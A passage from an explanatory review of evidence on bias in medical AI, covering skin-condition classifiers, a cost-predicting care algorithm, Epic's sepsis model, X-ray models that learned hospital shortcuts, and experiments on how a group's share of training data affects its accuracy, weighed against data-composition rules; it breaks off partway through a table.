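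The model was correct on 82.6% of held-out cases from sources like those used in training. On new cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, it was correct 73.6% of the time when clinicians took the photographs and 70.7% when patients did. Age, sex and skin type were not significantly associated with its errors, but the type of condition was. The new cases included more infections, such as ringworm and shingles, while the development data had more eczema, acne, psoriasis and moles.

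To test whether disease mix caused the drop, the team resampled the new cases to match the mix in the development data. Accuracy on clinicians' photographs rose by 10 points to 83.6%, which removed the whole gap. Resampling the held-out development cases to match the new clinics instead lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 78.9%, or 3.7 of the 9 points lost. Disease mix therefore explains between about two-fifths and all of the drop on clinicians' photographs, depending on which set is resampled, and the confidence intervals are wide.

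The finding on skin type is much weaker. Only 63 of the 1,480 cases with a recorded skin type were type V or VI, so the margin of error on the model's accuracy for dark skin is about 11 percentage points either way. The study could easily have missed a gap of 10 points. It shows that disease mix mattered but doesn't rule out an effect of skin tone.

Rikhye and colleagues then compared several ways to adapt the model. They used a fifth of the new cases for adaptation and the rest for testing.

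| Change to the model | Correct, clinicians' photographs | Correct, patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrated scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrained with randomly chosen new cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrained with new cases chosen for scarce diseases | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Chosen cases and recalibrated scores | 85.3% | 83.1% |

The comparison between random and chosen cases is the most useful result for anyone writing a composition rule. Retraining on a random sample, which was representative of the new clinics' patients, raised accuracy on clinicians' photographs by only 1.6 points. A sample with more cases of the diseases that were scarce in the original data raised it by 11.1 points. On patients' photographs, the chosen sample's advantage was only about 3 points, well within the margin of error. Retraining only the model's last layer worked about as well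 as retraining all of it, so a clinic with the right cases wouldn't need much computing power.

### Unfamiliar diseases compared with skin tone

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure and compare the two effects using public data. They used four existing image models: a network they had trained on HAM10000 and a second skin cancer archive; DermLIP and MONET, both trained on large collections of skin images and text; and DINOv3, trained on general photographs.

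For each dataset, the team left the model unchanged, used it to convert every image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. They measured accuracy on familiar diseases with the two cancer archives, and on unfamiliar diseases with SCIN, which is mostly rashes, infections and other conditions that aren't growths. For skin tone, they used Daneshjou and colleagues' 656 images and took the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among three skin-tone groups. All figures are balanced accuracies.

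| Model | Familiar diseases | Unfamiliar diseases | Fall | Skin-tone gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained network | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The cancer-trained network's drop from 0.62 to 0.21 was about three times as large as its gap between skin tones. That network did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest, so the skin-tone gaps had no consistent direction. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that disease matters more than skin tone.

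The simple classifier was trained on SCIN's own labels, so a lack of labels for its diseases doesn't explain the cancer-trained network's poor results. The team also tested the numbers each network produced, without any classifier, by counting how often an image's ten nearest neighbours shared its diagnosis. On this test, the cancer-trained network beat chance by 0.42 on the cancer archives but by only 0.06 on SCIN, where DermLIP beat chance by 0.23. Training on cancer alone seems to have taught the network little that could distinguish one rash from another. Ten labelled examples of each type of condition were enough for DermLIP to reach 0.41, while the cancer-trained network stayed at 0.19.

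The main comparison is less secure than these checks because the tasks had different numbers of possible answers. With eight, seven and two answers, guessing would score about 0.13, 0.14 and 0.50, so a gap of 0.14 is a larger share of the possible improvement over guessing in the two-answer skin-tone task than in the others. When each score is rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, the cancer-trained network's fall is 0.49 and its skin-tone gap is 0.28. Rescaling makes DermLIP's skin-tone gap larger than its fall. DINOv3's skin-tone gap was already slightly larger than its fall, and it remains larger after rescaling.

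But the skin-tone gaps may be mostly noise. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, about a quarter of them cancers. If a model were equally good in all three groups, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.65, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.11 between the best and worst scores. The groups also had different cancers, which could explain part of any real gap.

The fall may also be due to a change in image type. The cancer archives contain dermatoscope images, while SCIN contains ordinary photographs sent in by the public, so the cancer-trained network was tested on a new kind of image as well as new diseases. Both test collections come from the US, but Kunwor and colleagues use them as stand-ins for clinics in poorer settings. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the models on patients from such clinics.

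Results from a public competition also suggest that gaps in disease coverage matter. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* that the best algorithm's balanced accuracy in a 2019 challenge fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on more realistic images, and that diagnoses missing from the training data were especially hard to classify. They also caution that existing studies of dermatoscope images can rarely separate the effects of pigmentation from those of lesion type, body site and photography.

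### What a quota by skin tone would leave open

Suppose a regulator required a third of the training images to come from each of three skin-tone groups. A developer could comply using only images of moles and melanomas, then sell the classifier to general clinics where most patients have eczema or ringworm. An inspector who checked only the skin-tone counts would not notice that those diseases were missing from the training data.

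The Stanford images suggest how much could remain even for cancer. Suppose a quota worked so well that ModelDerm became as good on dark skin as on light skin for both common and uncommon cancers. It would still miss about 75% of the cancers in the dark-skinned group, compared with 59% in the light-skinned group, because more of them are uncommon. (These patients don't reflect the mix in an ordinary clinic, so the figures illustrate the problem and don't predict its size.)

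A rule that covered disease as well as skin tone might close more of the gap. The best evidence for this is Rikhye and colleagues' experiment with chosen cases. The rule would have to refer to the diseases seen where the product will be used, since a cancer clinic and a family doctor see very different patients. Article 10 could be read this way because it refers to a system's intended purpose and setting.

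Disease coverage alone wouldn't be enough either. Daneshjou and colleagues note that redness is hard to capture in photographs of dark skin, so a thousand images of eczema on light skin may not teach a model much about eczema on dark skin. A thorough rule would require images of each disease in each skin-tone group. With 419 conditions, three groups and 100 cases per combination, a developer would need 125,700 cases, about three times as many as Rikhye and colleagues had for their model. For the rarest diseases, 100 cases on dark skin may not exist in any archive. A realistic rule would cover the common diseases and require the software to pass unfamiliar cases to a doctor.

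Some relevant differences may also be missing from any list of diseases and skin tones. Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, studied software that outlines a lesion before a classifier judges it. Errors were strongly linked to low contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin, but only weakly to the patient's overall skin tone, although the data included few people with dark skin. The software also did worse on two types of lesion than on two others with fewer images. A developer could meet a quota for every skin tone and disease and still have too few images of lesions that are hard to see against the skin.

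## Hospital prediction models: harm with other causes

Several of the best-known cases in which hospital software worked badly for Black patients, women or a new hospital were caused mainly by something other than missing patients. One product predicted the wrong thing, some X-ray models learned to recognise the hospital as well as the disease, and other models may have learned from diagnoses that were wrong more often for some groups. Supporters of composition rules often cite such cases, but adding patients from the affected group could leave these errors in place.

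### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so commercial software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. It compared the product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their health records.

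The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors may have kept Black patients from getting as much care.

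To estimate the effect on selection, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so someone comparing 12% with 17.7% might have concluded that the software favoured them.

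### Why more Black patients would have left the error in place

Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same illnesses, but the white patient's care will cost $10,000 next year and the Black patient's will cost $8,199. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the white patient first. Adding a million Black patients to the training data would not change that order, because the model would still be right about cost. Under the scaling law, more examples from a group reduce the error in predicting the chosen target, but they can't correct a poor choice of target.

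Obermeyer and colleagues tested this directly. They trained three new models on the same patients and inputs and changed only the target.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
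| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled, even though the make-up of the data did not change. The model that predicted illness was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers suggested keeping the same patients and inputs but predicting a combination of health and cost. This change cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

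An evaluation requirement would have exposed the problem only if it specified testing against illness, since the software would have passed a test of how well it predicted cost for each race. Group-robust training on the cost target would not have fixed the problem either, for the same reason. Human review didn't help much. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

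### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that updates its estimate of each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Epic built the original version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

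Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, and only about one in eight of those hospitalisations involved sepsis.

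Much of the dispute over these figures is about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had relied on billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called "imprecise" in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay without showing when it began, so an alert that came too late to be useful can still count as a success in a test based on codes.

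Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the original model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics could therefore raise the patient's score, and the model would seem to predict what the doctor already suspected. Epic replied to the Michigan study that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a new threshold can't improve the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

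The original model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which covered nine hospitals. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that its alerts were little better than random ones at identifying patients without sepsis in two county emergency departments. A composition rule requiring data from more kinds of hospital might have helped with this part of the problem. However, a larger dataset with the same billing codes and antibiotic input would have had the same flaws.

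### What the second version changed

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of model and lets each hospital tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the new one. The original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site.

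| Health system | Black patients | Sepsis rate | AUC, version 2 | Alert threshold for 60% sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 15% | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 5% | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 66% | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 43% | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model ranked patients most accurately at the two hospital systems with the most Black patients. Wong and colleagues found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity affected performance independently of how common sepsis was in each group. They attribute the variation between sites mainly to how sick the patients were and whether sepsis began before or after admission. A racial quota for the training data would not have addressed either factor.

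The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital couldn't safely copy another's setting. The model also depended on laboratory speed because it can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before a blood count was available, and changing the training data wouldn't make the results arrive sooner.

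Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86, similar to that of tuned versions elsewhere, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the redesign. The AUC was lower for white patients, at 0.84, than for any other racial group.

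However, that figure counts each hospital stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. When the team instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alarms for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

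Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. With an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts. A regulator could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming result from the same model and patients, depending on the counting method it required. At the four systems with tuned models, a score-by-score test gave a better AUC range of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, but staff would still have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

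### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. They trained a model on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together. Its AUC was 0.93 on new patients from those two places but 0.82 on patients from Indiana.

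The AUC of 0.93 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the data. The same model scored 0.81 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.73 on the NIH's. It did better on the combined set because recognising the hospital helped it guess the diagnosis. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH's.

We can estimate the AUC of a model that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone. About 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pick one image of each kind at random, about 73% of the time the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the model ranks them correctly. About 25% of the time, both come from the same hospital, and the model is right half the time. The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

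A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of the image also revealed the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish ward images from emergency department images every time, partly because the departments used machines from different makers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model built for one hospital could learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

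In an experiment directly relevant to composition rules, the team then built five datasets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from the NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
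| 5% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

All five datasets would satisfy a rule that required equal numbers from each hospital. The more the disease rates differed between hospitals, the better the model scored in tests at the hospitals that supplied the data. The dataset with equal disease rates produced the worst result there and the best in Indiana. The Indiana comparison is weak because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

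A composition rule could require similar disease rates at every site, but it would be hard to follow. The developer would also have to balance the rates by department, scanner and anything else visible in the image, which would mean discarding data or repeating scarce cases. Testing at an outside hospital is simpler and doesn't require identifying the shortcut beforehand. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues used such a test in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) and found a similar failure in COVID-19 models, which were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources but poor on those from new ones.

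Training on more varied data still had some value. In Indiana, the model trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.73 and the one trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.82 for the model trained on both, though these confidence intervals overlap too. Training on data from several hospitals may improve a model but also make its internal test results less trustworthy.

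### The dispute over underdiagnosis

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often models classified sick people as healthy, using three public collections of chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and the NIH. In the Boston data, the models made this error more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rates were often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

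Having few images from a group can't explain the whole pattern. Women made up 48% of the Boston images and still fared worse than men. Combining the three collections into one of 707,626 images didn't remove the gaps for women and young people. The NIH collection came from a research hospital that selects its patients. In that collection alone, men and people over 80 fared worst, although it included few images from people over 80.

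*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that differences in disease rates could produce much of this. At Stanford, 9% of X-rays from Black women over 40 showed no disease, compared with 21% from Black women under 40. A model that can tell age from an X-ray may take this difference into account.

Suppose a faint shadow is five times as likely in a healthy patient as in a sick one. By Bayes' rule, a woman with this shadow has a 33% chance of being healthy if she is in the older group and a 57% chance if she is in the younger group. With a threshold of 50%, the model would flag the older woman and clear the younger one, even though both have the same shadow. It would therefore miss more sick young women and give fewer healthy ones a false alarm. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this combination of errors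 in most of their comparisons, but interpreted it as evidence of selective underdiagnosis rather than random error.

The labels are the other possible cause. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, called such labels "silver" at best. If radiologists miss more disease in women, a model will learn to do the same. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider this likely and warn that models could amplify the bias.

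Bernhardt and colleagues reply that the study couldn't have detected this, because its test labels came from the same reports as its training labels. Biased labels can hide a model's bias or make a fair model look biased. Suppose the reports wrongly describe 20 of 100 sick women as healthy. A model that copies the reports would clear those 20 and show no errors on the test, while a perfect model would flag all 100 and show 20 false alarms.

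Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that unequal rates of missed disease put patients at a disadvantage whatever the cause. This is true for the patients, but the remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues note that developers can correct for differences in population and disease rates by resampling the data, reweighting it or adjusting thresholds. Resampling changes the composition of the data, so a rule on composition could help with these differences. For biased labels, Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

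The evidence best supports disease rates as the cause of the gap between age groups. It doesn't settle what causes the gaps by race or sex, and these labels alone can't settle that. Corrections may not last, since the rebalanced models that Yang and colleagues tested often lost their fairness at new hospitals. Newer models also have gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of around 20 percentage points in missed disease between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

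### Which rules would have caught these failures?

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) reviewed 87 publications and classified the sources of bias they reported. Data representation was the most common source but accounted for less than half of the total, at 38%. Algorithm design accounted for 21% and labels for 19%. These figures count how often researchers named each cause, not how much harm it did.

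| Cause | Composition rule | Evaluation requirement | Robustness requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: cost in place of illness (Obermeyer and colleagues) | No. More patients with the same target repeat the error. | Yes, if the test measures illness. No, if it measures cost. | No. The error occurs even when nothing changes. |
| Site-specific signals: the hospital as a clue to pneumonia (Zech and colleagues) | Only if it balances disease rates across sites and equipment. A quota for each hospital would not be enough. | Yes, if the test uses a hospital outside the training data. | Yes, if the range of conditions includes new hospitals. |
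| Biased labels: disease missing from the reports (possible in Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues) | No, though resampling can help with differing disease rates. | Only with independent labels, such as new expert readings or confirmed outcomes. | No, if the test labels share the bias. |

The Epic model fits more than one row because it used a poor definition of sepsis and an input that revealed doctors' suspicions, and because hospitals differed greatly.

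Defenders of the EU AI Act can object that the table presents a composition rule as little more than a quota. Article 10 also covers how developers label their data and what they assume the data measure. Under such a rule, the maker of the care management software would have had to consider whether cost was a fair measure of need, and an inspector could have asked for evidence that it was equally fair for Black and white patients.

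This is a good reply, and with it a broad data rule could well catch a wrong target before anyone uses the product. But choosing cost didn't look careless, because sicker patients do cost more on average and the whole industry used it the same way. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing scores with health records, so an inspector who wanted more than a written justification would have had to ask for the same comparison. For X-ray labels, the inspector could ask experts to re-read a sample from each group. But those experts might share the original doctors' blind spots, as the dermatologists who missed more cancers on dark skin did, so the safest check is a diagnosis confirmed by another test.

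## Does adding data from a group improve results for that group?

A composition rule helps only if a model does better for a group once it has more data from that group. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, in each of three public collections, an X-ray model performed best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were rarer in the training data. This suggests that more data would help those patients, but they may also be harder to diagnose. To find out whether more data would help, researchers have to change the data and keep everything else the same.

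### Changing a group's share from 0% to 100%

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, skin cancer in images from HAM10000, and toxic language in online comments. For each task, they trained a base model on a random sample, then divided the data into two groups by a single trait, such as sex. They fine-tuned copies of the base model on 11 datasets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They ran each version nine times.

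The table shows how much a group's balanced accuracy changed, in percentage points, as its allocation rose from 0% to 100%. Each figure is an average across the two groups, taken from straight lines fitted to the results. The last column is for models in which the team adjusted only the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer.

| Data | Groups | Whole model tuned | Last layer tuned |
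|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Side or frontal view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed machine | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin images | Source collection | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin images | Women or men | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin images | Random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |
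| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation or none | 9.4 | 0.0 |

A chest X-ray model fine-tuned without images of women did about as well on women as one fine-tuned only on women. Race made just as little difference, but the X-ray view and machine mattered more. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source collection when its fine-tuning data included none of them. Judging by the random split, where allocation should have no effect, a change of about one point in the skin results could be chance.

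The base model had already been trained on data from every group, so a 0% allocation means only that the group was absent from the second round of training. When the team trained models from scratch, allocation had a much larger effect, and loss changed about ten times as fast as in last-layer tuning.

All the datasets were the same size, so each image added from one group replaced one from the other. A result near zero therefore means that images of men improved results for women about as much as images of women did. More images of either sex might still have helped. In the scaling law, the first term for such a group is already small.

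Alloula and colleagues tried to fit that law to the chest X-rays, but the estimates were too unstable to use for calculating how many women were enough. The constant σ came out at 0 for one sex and 278 for the other, with a standard deviation of 647.

The team also tested three common explanations for why allocation matters: the group was rare in the base model's data, the base model served it badly, or one outcome was much more common than the other in that group. None of these explained the results across all the data. On the online comments, though, the second and third fitted closely, with correlations of 0.93 and −0.95, so they may still matter in some settings.

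### Why allocation matters for some groups

Alloula and colleagues propose another explanation, the *latent separation hypothesis*. A pre-trained model turns each image into a list of numbers (1,024 in the chest X-ray model), and the last layer uses them to produce an answer. If men and women with the same diagnosis get similar numbers, a rule learned from men will also work for women. But if side and frontal views of the same disease get very different numbers, the model has to be trained on both.

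They demonstrated the idea with a small network that sorted red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. The network has to recognise the digit to do this, but it can ignore the colour. Accuracy on low digits dropped sharply as their share of the fine-tuning data fell, while changing the share of red digits made hardly any difference. The usual explanations don't account for this contrast, because the groups were equally common and the base network was equally accurate on them.

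Some groups are much easier for a model to tell apart than others. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for classifiers trained to identify a patient's group from medical images, across 11 combinations of dataset and trait.

To measure the separation, Alloula and colleagues use *total variation distance*. Let P and Q be the distributions of the model's numbers for two groups of patients with the same diagnosis. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set S of possible values:

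TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, if 30% of sick women and 25% of sick men fall in some region, and no region has a larger difference, the distance is 0.05.

The team then proved a limit on how much allocation can matter. Take two models that share the same internal features but whose last layers were trained on different mixes of groups. Let Acc₁(a) and Acc₂(a) be their balanced accuracies on group a, and Acc₁ and Acc₂ their overall balanced accuracies. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for both sick and healthy patients, then

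|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

The last layer divides the possible lists of numbers into a "disease" region and a "no disease" region. If no region's probability differs by more than ε between the groups, each model's accuracy on a group is within ε of its overall accuracy. Between two models, the change in a group's accuracy is therefore within 2ε of the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.03 and a change of 0.2 percentage points in overall accuracy, a group's accuracy can change by at most 6.2 points.

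The limit guarantees that allocation has a small effect when the distance between groups is small, but a large distance only allows a large effect. The evidence that well-separated groups do depend more on allocation comes from the experiments. Separation and sensitivity to allocation had correlations of 0.33 to 0.93 across whole-model tuning and training from scratch.

Those correlations matter because the proof doesn't cover most real training. It holds only if the internal features stay fixed, as they do when a developer tunes only the last layer. If the developer trains the whole model, the two models no longer share the same features, so the proof no longer applies. Alloula and colleagues found that the separation stayed roughly constant anyway, which may explain why the pattern still held.

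Estimating ε is also hard. The team measured the distance for each of the model's numbers separately and took the average. Two groups can look alike on each number and still differ in how the numbers combine, so this average can be smaller than the distance the proof requires. Small samples, however, make groups look further apart than they are. On the skin images, even random groups had a distance above 0.25, so the limit was more than 50 points and almost uninformative.

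To test cause and effect, the team trained a chest X-ray model to make its groups less distinct. The distance between the groups fell by about 13%, and the effect of allocation fell from one point to zero. Overall accuracy also dropped from 79.4% to 73.7%, which makes this training a poor remedy.

### Choosing which data to collect

A developer could measure the separation between groups before paying for more data. Alloula and colleagues measured it in two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. In both, groups defined by how technicians took the X-ray were the furthest apart, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and sex. The team predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data would matter most for the groups defined by how the X-ray was taken.

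Balancing the data by X-ray view or machine type raised average group accuracy by about two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. For this task, a developer with a limited budget would do better to buy side-view and portable X-rays than to balance the data by sex.

The result covers only one diagnosis and broad groups. Even if "white" and "non-white" patients are interchangeable, some ethnic groups within the second category may not be. Alloula and colleagues warn that companies could misuse the hypothesis to avoid investing in data from marginalised groups.

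### Borrowing patients from other hospitals

Alloula and colleagues drew their extra images from the same collections as their test images, but a developer that needs more data on patients from a small group often has to get it from another source. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this situation in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using records from 12 US hospitals to predict which intensive care patients would die.

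A larger dataset usually improves a model, but adding data from elsewhere also makes the training set less like the patients the model is for. Suppose the target hospital's own data score 0 for difference from its patients and another hospital's data score 0.4. If the developer adds 1,500 outside patients to 1,500 local ones, the average difference is 0.2. If it adds 4,500, the average is 0.3. The extra data help only if the benefit of a larger dataset outweighs the harm from this mismatch.

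In the experiments, adding data could improve or worsen results. Adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Differences in patients' age, sex and race didn't reliably predict how well a model from one hospital would work at another, even though the share of patients who were Black ranged from 1% to 53%.

How easily a simple classifier could use full records to tell two hospitals' patients apart was a better guide. The classifier's score had a correlation of −0.30 with performance at the other hospital, which leaves about nine-tenths of the variation unexplained. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

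Results for the worst-served group were less predictable. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the drop.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied ethnic groups directly, using the same 12 hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital and retrained the model. As a control, they instead added 1,000 more patients from the original hospital. In a separate experiment, they added patients from only one ethnic group.

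They found no reliable link between the change in a group's share of the data and the change in accuracy for that group. Neither the number of patients added from the group nor the similarity of the two hospitals' patients within it predicted the result. At hospital 458, for instance, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy for Black and white patients but generally reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

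The one exception was that Black patients benefited from a larger share, more patients and more similar patients with one of the three types of model, a neural network for data that change over time. Black patients were the largest minority at most of these hospitals, so this may be a real effect that there was too little data to detect in other groups.

The small groups make the result less certain. At hospital 199, where fewer than 2% of patients were Black, a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients, and one changed prediction would move the model's accuracy for them by 14 points. The experiment shows that a developer can't count on data from other sources to help a group, but it is too imprecise to show that increasing the group's share of the data has no effect.

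Adding patients from the same hospital generally improved accuracy overall and for the groups, although some groups did worse. Data from at least one of the 11 other hospitals usually helped more. But with that many hospitals to compare, one will often look better by luck, so the comparison somewhat undervalues local data.

### Different death rates and recalibration

Tan and colleagues found that outcome rates explained more than group shares did. Shen and colleagues reported a death rate of 1.9% at Hospital 73 and 5% to 10% at the others. A model trained on a mixture of hospitals can predict too many or too few deaths at each.

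The team measured this with the *mean discrepancy*, the gap between the share of a group's patients the model expects to die and the share who do. Since every surplus or missing death means at least one wrong prediction,

mean discrepancy ≤ 1 − accuracy

For minority groups, added data tended to improve accuracy when it reduced the gap between the share of patients the model predicted would die and the share who did. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because the gap limits accuracy. If 10% of a group's patients die and the model predicts death for 4%, at least 6% of its predictions are wrong. But a model can also predict the right number of deaths while picking the wrong patients. To use the gap when choosing data, a developer needs to know the group's death rate at the target hospital, which a table of the training data's ethnic make-up wouldn't include.

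Recalibration can also correct predicted death rates. Tan and colleagues set aside 200 more patients from the same mix of hospitals as the training data and used their data to adjust the models' scores. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the best, median or worst of the candidate hospitals.

| Hospital added | Black patients: added data only / with recalibration | "Other" patients: added data only / with recalibration | White patients: added data only / with recalibration |
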